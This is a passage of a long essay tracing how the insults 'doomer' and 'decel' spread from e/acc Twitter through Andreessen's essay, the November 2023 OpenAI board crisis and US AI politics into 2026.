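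The musician Grimes, who told him she was "anti-doomer" herself, thought it was having the opposite effect. She said people sent her the accelerationists' posts in a panic. At parties, she said, people who only wanted researchers to understand how AI models work would first apologise at length and insist they weren't doomers. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that within a year of the movement's first posts, some people in its social circle were already wary of bringing up safety.

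### The echo of "incel"

"Decel" ends like "incel", and the resemblance adds contempt. According to Prospect's *The secret language of incels*, "incel" began with a Canadian named Alana, who started a supportive website for lonely people in 1997 and called them "invcels", short for "involuntary celibates". Dictionary.com now defines an incel as a member of an online subculture of men who can't find sexual partners and typically blame women for it.

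Members of that subculture turned "-cel" into a suffix. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (2024) reports that the first part of such a word usually names the trait that a man blames for his lack of success with women, or something he does to cope with it. It also found that these word parts help users show that they belong and gain status. By 2022 the suffix had spread to general internet humour. *"-cel" meaning in English*, an entry based on Wiktionary data, includes a tweet from that November whose author claims to be one of several "napcels".

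The closest model for "decel" is "wordcel", an insult for people who are good with words and, by implication, little else. Know Your Meme's *Wordcel / Shape Rotator / Mathcel* traces it to a 4chan post of June 2019, but it took off only after a machine-learning specialist who posts as roon used it in a Twitter quarrel in October 2021. Andreessen made it famous with two tweets on 2 February 2022, about four months before the first effective accelerationist posts. VICE's *OK, WTF Are Wordcels and Shape Rotators?* explained that month that the suffix implies "a stifled loser", although "wordcel" has nothing to do with sex. MEL Magazine had read the suffix more sympathetically, as a sign of disillusionment among graduates whose degrees had not brought them money or respect. People don't use "decel" in that second sense.

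The founders moved in circles where "-cel" was a fashionable insult, and Andreessen, who had popularised "wordcel", took part in the conversation that contains the first recorded "decels". This makes an intended echo of "incel" plausible. Better evidence comes from the same transcript, where Jezos warned against giving "doomercel people" control of search engines and social media. "Doomer" contains no "cel", so he must have taken the ending from "incel" or the words modelled on it, and he applied it to much the same people he was calling decels.

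"Safetycel" works the same way but appears later. In December 2023, Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, listed "safetycels", people who want to put safety first, alongside "decels". "Decel" was well known by then, and somebody may have modelled "safetycel" on it. The word shows that people were hearing "-cel" as a reusable suffix, but it doesn't show what the first person to say "decel" had in mind.

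"Decel" could also have formed without any influence from "incel", as a plain shortening of "decelerationist" to its first two syllables. "Wordcel" can't be explained this way. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) puts the stress in "decel" on the first syllable, as in "incel", whereas "decelerate" has it on the second. But this doesn't settle the question, because the stress moved in the same way when people shortened "decaffeinated" to "decaf" and "detoxify" to "detox". Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, a blog post from the week of the 2023 Nobel Prizes, calls the word derogatory and explains it simply as short for "decelerationist".

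Wiktionary describes *decel* as "influenced by or derived via blend with incel". Influence seems the better guess, since shortening alone accounts for the form. None of the founders appears to have explained the coinage, but given "doomercel", Jezos very likely noticed the echo of "incel" and enjoyed it. Whether the word now comes across as an insult depends partly on the audience. Someone who spent 2022 on Twitter will probably hear "loser", while someone who sees it in a business article may take it as only an abbreviation.

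### From insult to dictionary word

The table follows the word up to the summer of 2024.

| Date | Where | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Adams, quoted by Wiktionary | "Decelerationists" are followers of Schumacher and Sale |
| 2022 | Sorgner, quoted by Wiktionary | "Decelerationists" are impractical dreamers |
| 10 July 2022 | Jezos and bayeslord | "Proponents of deceleration", but no "decel" |
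| 3 March 2023 | diyhpl.us | Earliest dated "decel" about AI; hostile |
| October 2023 | Noahpinion | "Decel" explained to general readers as a derogatory word |
| 20 November 2023 | TechCrunch, quoted by Cambridge Dictionary | Neutral: people who want to build AI more carefully |
| December 2023 | CNBC, copied by Newsio | Neutral: supporters of slowing AI down |
| December 2023 | Santiago Cortés | Glossed as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers" |
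| By February 2024 | The New Atlantis | Accelerationists' word for the passive and overcautious |
| 29 July 2024 | Cambridge Dictionary | Neutral definition in a post on new words |

In a widely read account from December 2023, CNBC said the debate "known within tech circles as e/acc vs. decels" had been going on in Silicon Valley since 2021, but it can't have had that name then. The earliest known published use of "e/acc" is from 31 May 2022, and even the founders' own recollections go back only to about January of that year. The earliest dated "decel" came fourteen months after that first published use. CNBC may have meant the underlying disagreement about how fast to build AI, but in that case 2021 is far too late, because people had been arguing about it on LessWrong and elsewhere for well over a decade.

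Cambridge's post defines a decel as a person who thinks that the rapid pace of AI and other new technology will probably cause "very serious problems", and who wants people to slow it down on purpose. The post doesn't mark the word as an insult. Its usage example comes from a TechCrunch article that counts Musk and the other signatories of the March 2023 letter as decels, and says that they still want to build new AI. The definition leaves out most of the accusations that Jezos and Amjad had attached to the word, since it doesn't require a decel to be rich, want power or dislike technology.

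Cambridge's definition is still narrower than it looks, because it covers only people who both think AI is likely to cause serious problems and want to slow it down. Ben, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and wants a slowdown, fits it. Anna wants the same slowdown but puts the chance at 5%. If catastrophe is the only serious problem she has in mind, she is not a decel by this definition, though most accelerationists would still call her one.

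Noahpinion uses the word differently again, for people whose attitudes end up slowing progress, most of whom wouldn't call themselves decels. A man who fights a data centre because of the noise might count, even if he has no opinion about AI. Cambridge's definition excludes him because it depends on what a person believes.

The insult persisted alongside the neutral sense. In May 2025, ten months after Cambridge's post, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* complained that people who questioned the movement were still being "dismissed as 'decels' or 'doomers'". Critics also used the word as an adjective against its inventors, as in the 404 Media headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

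## How investors and the press spread the words in 2023

At the start of 2023, the people calling others "decels" were mostly pseudonymous Twitter users writing for a small audience. By December, newspapers and magazines were explaining "doomer", and sometimes "decel", to readers who had never heard of effective accelerationism. Investors did much to spread the words, above all Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, and reporters needed names for the two sides of the dispute.

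### "E/acc" in investors' profiles

Andreessen was in contact with the movement by 3 March, when he took part in the Twitter conversation that contains the first recorded use of "decels". By September, he and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). Wikipedia's *Effective accelerationism* cites a Business Insider report on such profiles from as early as July.

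Other supporters included co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. The New Atlantis reports that some of them also used the tag. In December, Smith (2023) joked in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?* that European founders who once displayed cartoon apes from the cryptocurrency boom now had "e/acc" as their badge.

The "e/acc" tag contained neither "decel" nor "doomer", but it made people curious about the movement, and anyone who looked it up soon learned whom its supporters opposed. The tag didn't reliably show what an investor believed. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds's article for The Independent, quotes the venture capitalist Nick Davidov, who dismissed the founders' cosmic physics and took e/acc to mean solving present problems with more technology.

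### Andreessen's essay

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of about 7,000 words published on 6 June, argued that AI could improve almost everything people care about. Andreessen predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator. He concluded that developing AI was a moral obligation, and he called the public's fear of it a moral panic like earlier ones about electric light and cars. He later said on a podcast that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

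In the essay, he applied "doomer" broadly to people who fear extinction, worry about hate speech and misinformation, or expect machines to take their jobs. He did share one common fear, that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error. He argued that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, but that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no goals because it isn't alive. He also asked what would falsify the doomers' hypothesis and how people would know they were approaching a danger zone.

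A partner at the venture firm Point Nine replied to Andreessen in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, agreeing with all of his hopes but not with his treatment of the risk. The partner argued that an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn everything on Earth into paperclips, including people. It wouldn't have to be alive or hate anyone to do so, just as a chess program doesn't have to be alive to take your queen.

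Andreessen's question about falsification is harder to answer. Safety advocates can't wait for an extinction to test their theory, so they need smaller predictions that could fail sooner. The March letter proposed independent audits partly to show when a system was becoming dangerous.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrowed an idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers", which refers to American bans on alcohol. Baptists supported the bans because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans kept legal shops from taking their customers.

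In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are people who truly believe in existential risk. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source software and left a few government-approved companies in control. He argued that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers said it would end "too big to fail" banks, but he wrote that the same banks had since grown much larger.

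This argument is stronger than a charge of bad faith because it holds even if the Baptists are right about the danger. A safety advocate could accept it and still want regulation, as long as large companies couldn't easily exploit the rules. For instance, the rules might apply only to the most expensive training runs, which start-ups can't afford anyway.

The March letter fits the theory poorly, since the heads of the leading companies did not sign it. The May statement is better evidence for Andreessen, because Altman signed it in the same month that he urged Congress to regulate AI. The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) also noted that none of the companies behind the statement had paused work on stronger models.

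The theory also applies to investors. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. The technology blog Disconnect sarcastically told readers to forget that his optimism might raise the value of AI companies. A financial interest doesn't make Andreessen wrong about regulation or a salaried researcher wrong about risk.

### "Paid to be doomers"

Andreessen suspected that some apparent "Baptists," or sincere believers in AI risk, were really "bootleggers," who stood to gain financially, because there was now a profession of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and risk researchers. "They are paid to be doomers," he wrote, and he said readers should treat their statements accordingly.

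The incentive he described is real, because a researcher whose next grant from a funder such as Open Philanthropy depends on AI being dangerous has a reason not to conclude that it is safe. But several prominent advocates were worried before there was much money in AI safety, or gave up money because of their concerns. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before there was much funding for such work, and Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks.

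Andreessen attributed a different motive to people who had built AI and then warned about it. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. That may be true of some AI builders, but outsiders would have trouble telling them from people who sincerely regret their work.

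Andreessen's examples of paid critics were also uneven. The writer Alan Jacobs, whose notes appear on a copy of the essay, followed a link that was supposed to show a university paying people to attack AI. The link led to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

### The comparison with a cult

Andreessen's last charge was that "AI risk" had become a cult. He placed it in a Californian tradition that includes the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and linked to a LessWrong post about one person's experiences at and around MIRI. He then inserted AI terms in brackets into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society. In his version, the transformation was the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events believers call for were AI bans and airstrikes on data centres.

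Applied this way, the definition would fit almost any forecast of enormous change. Andreessen himself expected AI to transform society and thought it might be the best thing civilisation had ever created. Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, considers effective accelerationism a "meta-religion", and Dodds reports that one businessman called it a cult too.

Andreessen also made Yudkowsky's support for airstrikes look typical of AI's critics, although the March letter had asked for much less. Jacobs called Yudkowsky about as "out-there" as a critic of AI can get. Although Jacobs himself saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, he complained that calling people cultists did not answer their question.

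The press picked up Andreessen's vocabulary almost at once. SiliconANGLE (2023), a trade publication, summarised the essay on the day it appeared, including its passages on "doomers" and bootleggers. The next morning, in *Fortune*'s *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, Gordon (2023) wrote that Andreessen had attacked several "doomer" myths, including one about hate speech and misinformation. Gordon put the word in quotation marks but used it as broadly as Andreessen had. The Free Press, an American online newspaper, ran the essay for general readers as *AI Will Save the World*.

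In October, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* drew a rebuttal from Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, as Mother Jones noted.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI was unusual because the board of a non-profit controlled the business. In November 2023, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

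On Friday 17 November, OpenAI board members D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever fired Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned within hours. That night the AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis told his followers on X (formerly Twitter) that this was the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". An Elon Musk fan account posted that the doomers had won.

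By Saturday the explanation had reached the business press. *Fortune* (2023) said the exact cause was unclear but reported a leading early theory that linked the firing to a split between "accelerationists" and "doomers". *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023), in *The Washington Post*, reported that some employees had seen Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission.

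Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that afternoon. Lichtenberg (2023) reported on Sunday, in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, that he had also shared a thread over the weekend started by Matt Parlmer, who runs a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had used their one shot on a ridiculous stunt and would be unwelcome in sane company for some time. Beff Jezos replied that these people had always planned to infiltrate and subvert, and advised his followers to choose boards friendly to e/acc.

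Lichtenberg also quoted David Sacks, then best known as an investor and an ally of Musk. Sacks wanted Altman back, a new board of founders and investors, and the non-profit turned into an ordinary company. Lichtenberg took this as a sign that Silicon Valley was tired of doomers. The quoted post doesn't contain the word, though Sacks later used it himself.

Late on Sunday the board made Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. Many people in the industry regarded Shear as a doomer, which seemed to confirm the theory. On Monday, Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and he signed the employees' letter calling on the board to resign. According to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), the employees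 accused the board in the letter of suggesting that destroying the company would be "consistent with its mission".

OpenAI announced Altman's return, with a new board, late on Tuesday evening in San Francisco. By then it was Wednesday 22 November in Europe.

### How reporters explained the words

Most reporters defined "doomer" by contrasting it with another term. Lichtenberg contrasted doomers, who worry that AI is an existential risk, with "accelerationists", who welcome AI. He added that Musk, surprisingly, led the doomers. This was a strange position for Musk, since Jezos had praised him in March and Sacks now wanted to give him shares in OpenAI.

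The Economist preferred the pair "doomers" and "boomers". It defined doomers as people who believe that unchecked AI poses an existential risk "and hence advocate stricter regulations". The word "hence" presents the policy as a consequence of the forecast, though many people hold one without the other. The article also gave each side a commercial motive, saying that doomers tended to be rich companies with an early lead and secret models, while boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and liked open-source software.

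In The Economist's account, OpenAI was a doomer company and Altman, who had asked Congress for regulation, belonged partly to both camps, so readers who learned the words there would have had trouble telling which side fired him.

The technology site TechCrunch used both insults in the title of an explainer, *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors* (2023). This is very likely the 20 November article from which Cambridge Dictionary later took its example of "decel". In *Slate*, Nitish Pahwa wrote that accelerationists saw the firing as their "shot heard 'round the world", a phrase Americans associate with the start of the Revolutionary War.

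Within days the word "doomer" had spread beyond the business press. A column in *The Scotsman* on 22 November, which the University of Edinburgh republished, described the British government as in thrall to the doomers, citing the AI safety summit it had held that month. The culture magazine *Dazed* put doomers at one end of a spectrum and effective accelerationists at the other. In a column that MNByChoice shared on a forum, the writer Cory Doctorow glossed effective altruism as "(doomers)" and complained that the affair had forced the details of an absurd debate on millions of normal people.

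Reporters took up "doomer" more readily than "decel". That week, *Fortune*, *The Economist*, *The Scotsman* and *Dazed* all called one side "doomers", while "decel" appeared mainly in the technology press and in attacks on the board. "Doomer" was easier to understand, since anyone who knows the word "doom" can roughly guess its meaning.

### The "decel coup"

Mike Solana gave the fullest version of the accelerationists' story in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, an essay for the technology newsletter Pirate Wires. He wrote that a few members of a "decel cult" had captured the non-profit and tried to cripple the company to save the world from an imaginary demon. The newsletter post *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* likewise treated safetyists, decels, doomers and effective altruists as more or less one group, though it granted that they did not overlap completely.

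An observer who had heard no explanation from the board could reasonably suspect that fear of AI was involved in Altman's firing. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Solana added that both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and that none of the directors who fired Altman stood to lose money if the company failed. Toner had also quarrelled with Altman over a publication in which, Solana thought, she attacked OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic.

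The theory has trouble explaining the votes, because links to effective altruism account for only two of the four that were needed. The board had six members, and Altman and Brockman were certain to object, so all four of the others had to agree. Solana called D'Angelo arguably the only sane one of the four and mentioned his competing product as a possible motive. He could only guess that Sutskever was frightened by OpenAI's progress or had been talked into it. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023), published that December, counted the story of a vote by "decelerationists" among the "more lurid accounts" of the affair.

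People close to the events contradicted the theory almost from the start. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees that the decision to remove Altman was not a response to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Solana quoted this and found it an absurd reason to risk the company. Shear, who had been labeled a doomer, said publicly when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

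In early 2024 a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part. The directors mainly feared that Altman was gathering power and making himself impossible to supervise. Workers had also accused him of dishonest and sometimes psychologically abusive behaviour. Altman denied ever trying to manipulate the board but admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it.

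OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but former directors without that interest also said the main reason was that Altman had been dishonest. In a podcast that May, Toner said Altman had repeatedly withheld or misrepresented information. In 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a long memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

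Safety had some bearing on the dispute. One of Toner's complaints was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and the non-profit controlled the company because its founders thought AI could be dangerous. But a director can want accurate information about safety without wanting to delay AI. None of these accounts shows that the board fired Altman to slow AI down, which is what "decel coup" implies.

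Solana noticed that people on his own side, who normally loved start-ups, had spent the week cheering for Microsoft. He asked whether they might belong to a cult too.

The simpler story of doomers against accelerationists lasted anyway. After Altman's return, The Free Press described the affair as both a battle for a business and a contest between effective altruists and e/acc. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called it a "religious schism" more than a managerial dispute. The board had left its reasons vague, and the simpler story was easy to understand and already in circulation.

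### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

On 1 December, nine days after the crisis ended, Baker-White (2023) revealed in the *Forbes* article *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* that Beff Jezos was Verdon, who by then had founded a start-up. Reporters could now profile a named physicist instead of a cartoonish account and a set of memes.

Verdon told *Forbes* that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. The newsletter Studio Dirt reported that he described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said that algorithms rewarded the intensity of his online character. Insults such as "decel" suited that approach because they are short and likely to provoke a reply.

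More introductions to the movement followed. Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) told readers in January to expect to hear a lot more about it, and Dodds built part of his article around Verdon. The unmasking probably encouraged such pieces, but it came so soon after the OpenAI crisis that nobody can say how many would have been commissioned anyway.

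Critics also spread the words by explaining them. The technology writer Molly White wrote in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that accelerationists use the names "doomers" and "decels" to dismiss people who point out risks. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* described "decel" as presumably a play on "incel".

### How much the words spread

These articles show that the words were reaching new kinds of readers, but they don't measure how often people used them. Studio Dirt put Verdon's Twitter following at 67,100, while Andreessen had about 1.2 million followers when his essay appeared, so a post Andreessen shared could reach about eighteen times as many followers as one that only Verdon posted. The movement itself was small by comparison. Dodds mentions a gathering of about 65 people and a club night that attracted hundreds.

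Counting headlines or internet searches would be a more direct test, but raw totals would be unreliable for both words. A count of "doomer" would include climate pessimists and the 4chan cartoon, and engineers have long used "decel" for a motor slowing down. Even a count limited to articles about AI would include both people who used the words as insults and people who, like White, objected to them.

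## How the labels entered American politics, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 American legislators were writing bills about AI, which gave opponents of those bills a practical reason to discredit their supporters. "Doomer" reached the White House in 2025. "Decel" spread less in politics, although a news site eventually applied it to the president.

### The fight over SB 1047

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for the ability to cause mass harm, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

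One of the best-known jibes from the bill's opponents used neither "doomer" nor "decel". That summer Garry Tan of Y Combinator responded to a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, including groups funded by Jaan Tallinn. "EA just doing EA things," he wrote, according to Fortune (2024). "EA" refers to a real movement with known donors, so readers can check whether the label applies, as it did here. But the label has no bearing on whether the bill was good, and it leaves out supporters with no tie to the movement. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, called the average Californian its most important supporter.

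The two sides were more polite in their formal exchanges. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, complained about what the two firms had been telling start-up founders in letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website, but he also called them "respected, talented organizations". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that it was confident he meant to protect Californians, "a laudable goal, to be sure". It said the bill would hinder innovation, weaken America's lead and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. Astral Codex Ten described the same firm's public campaign as confrontational and dishonest. That description may be accurate despite the polite letter, since the firm wrote the letter to a senator and its posts for followers.

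Opponents also accused SB 1047's backers of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that suit the companies it is supposed to regulate. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection of objections published by the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes one critic who called the bill an attack on open source and "a play for regulatory capture". The accusation was odd, since The Markup (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had all sent lawmakers lengthy letters against the bill.

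Some coverage of the bill divided the AI world into "accel" and "decel", but this was journalists' shorthand, and the lobbyists' formal statements didn't rely on it. The lobbyists mainly complained that the bill's language was too vague, an objection that didn't depend on who sponsored it. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun lent weight to this complaint by opposing the bill.

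### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day. At first his officials criticised caution about AI without labelling the people who urged it. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June the government removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

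David Sacks, by then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, used "doomer" in an August 2025 post on X. He argued that vigorous competition between AI companies was healthy because it drove innovation, helped America win the AI race and avoided "centralized control". "This is good news — that the Doomers did not expect," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, treated the post as part of an argument that business readers already knew about.

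No particular bill was at stake in Sacks's post, which used "doomers" fairly precisely to mean people whose forecast he thought had failed. His criticism was fair if they had expected one company to race far ahead of the others, but close competition doesn't show that AI is safe. Many safety advocates consider a tight race dangerous in itself, because a company that stops to test its model may fall behind.

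In October, Sacks also accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had written about his fears of the technology, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) summarized Sacks's position as the claim that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic by one of the four main American competitors, and called this a convenient line for accelerationists. The same week, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that certain safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for billionaires behind the scenes. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

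By November, according to Roytburg (2025), Sacks was blaming the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a shadow network with roots in effective altruism. The phrase plays on "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 term for the alliance of generals and arms makers. The administration was then trying to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order to curb such laws. Sacks's claim, if true, gave state legislators less reason to respond to public worry about AI.

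The new phrase changed what "doomer" meant. In August a doomer was someone with a wrong prediction, but the members of an industrial complex are defined by who pays them, and their predictions hardly matter. The phrase also blurred the charge of sincerely expecting disaster with the charge of exaggerating the danger to profit from regulatory capture, though the two don't fit the same person. Andreessen's 2023 essay had kept them apart by calling the believers Baptists and the profiteers bootleggers. Sacks could correctly reply that a network has room for both, but he would then need to say whether Clark was a believer or a profiteer.

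### A "decel president"

In the spring of 2026, administration officials came to see an AI model itself as a national security threat, because Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software. They opposed the company's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and they discussed having the government review new models before release, much as Biden's administration had. Platformer called this the administration's "AI doomer moment" and joked that the doomer industrial complex now included a growing number of federal agencies. The column's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Sacks had recently left the czar job for a seat on a council of science advisers.

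The Trump administration's next actions were hard to describe as either acceleration or caution. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump first delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he issued a slimmer order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Then, on 12 June, the administration put two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had to switch both models off. The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign of how volatile American policy had become.

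These controls most likely prompted the 404 Media headline that called Trump a "decel president". The article mainly mocks his supporters in the technology industry. It begins with Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the effective accelerationists, and its subheading describes them as methodically shooting off their own toes. They had backed Trump to speed up AI, and his government had just taken two of the world's best models off the market.

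Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (29 June 2026) makes the same complaint and gives more of the history. In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast why they supported Trump. They had recently had a three-hour dinner with him at his golf club, and they read out with approval his platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI. They said Trump had told them, "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". They took this as a simple and correct view of the race with China, but in hindsight his remark that AI is scary also deserved some attention. Techdirt concluded that the two had cared more about access to power than about policy. That is a hostile reading, though they did spend a good part of the podcast complaining that Biden wouldn't meet them.

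Trump is not a decel by Cambridge Dictionary's definition, because he has never asked for a general slowdown. At most he fits the looser sense that Noahpinion used, since his controls held AI back. He had not joined the safety advocates either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, criticised the controls. MacKenzie, writing for the group, quoted its president's demand that the government regulate "consistently across industry, without favor".

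Others blamed the doomers for the same controls. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* argued that Anthropic's policy network had begged for government intervention out of self-interest and had now got it. Within one summer, the press had blamed both a decel in the White House and doomers in San Francisco for holding AI back. The technology site's headline shows that "decel" had become familiar enough to apply to a politician, but it was still a journalist's joke for readers who already knew the insult.

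### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported the exchange the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston, who also cited Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI had gained more public attention in a week than in the previous year. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and lawmakers began calling for regulation.

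Trump answered in a series of posts on Monday 14 September, calling the warnings a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", and grouping them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu described this as a war on "AI doomers", but the term was the reporter's own. Calling the danger a hoax is a different charge because it implies that somebody made it up, whereas a person can call Yudkowsky a doomer and still accept that he believes what he writes.

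Other officials attacked effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

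A memo that circulated in the White House the following week went further, claiming that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that they put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists work on shrimp welfare.) *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote it. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network. Amodei, who objects to being called a doomer, also denies being an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. But Scribner cites reporting by *TIME* that found deep links to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

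The United States was deciding whether to regulate frontier AI or join an international slowdown. Officials argued that either could give China the lead, and shrimp welfare has no bearing on that argument. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. If so, it wasn't clear that they were working. A *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, far more people than there are effective altruists. Worry seems to have grown after the campaign began, though the publicity around Coxon explains this better than the memes do.

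### The claim that donors bought the alarm

Basu reported that as Coxon's warnings spread, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Jezos had attached the same word to "decel" in March 2023.

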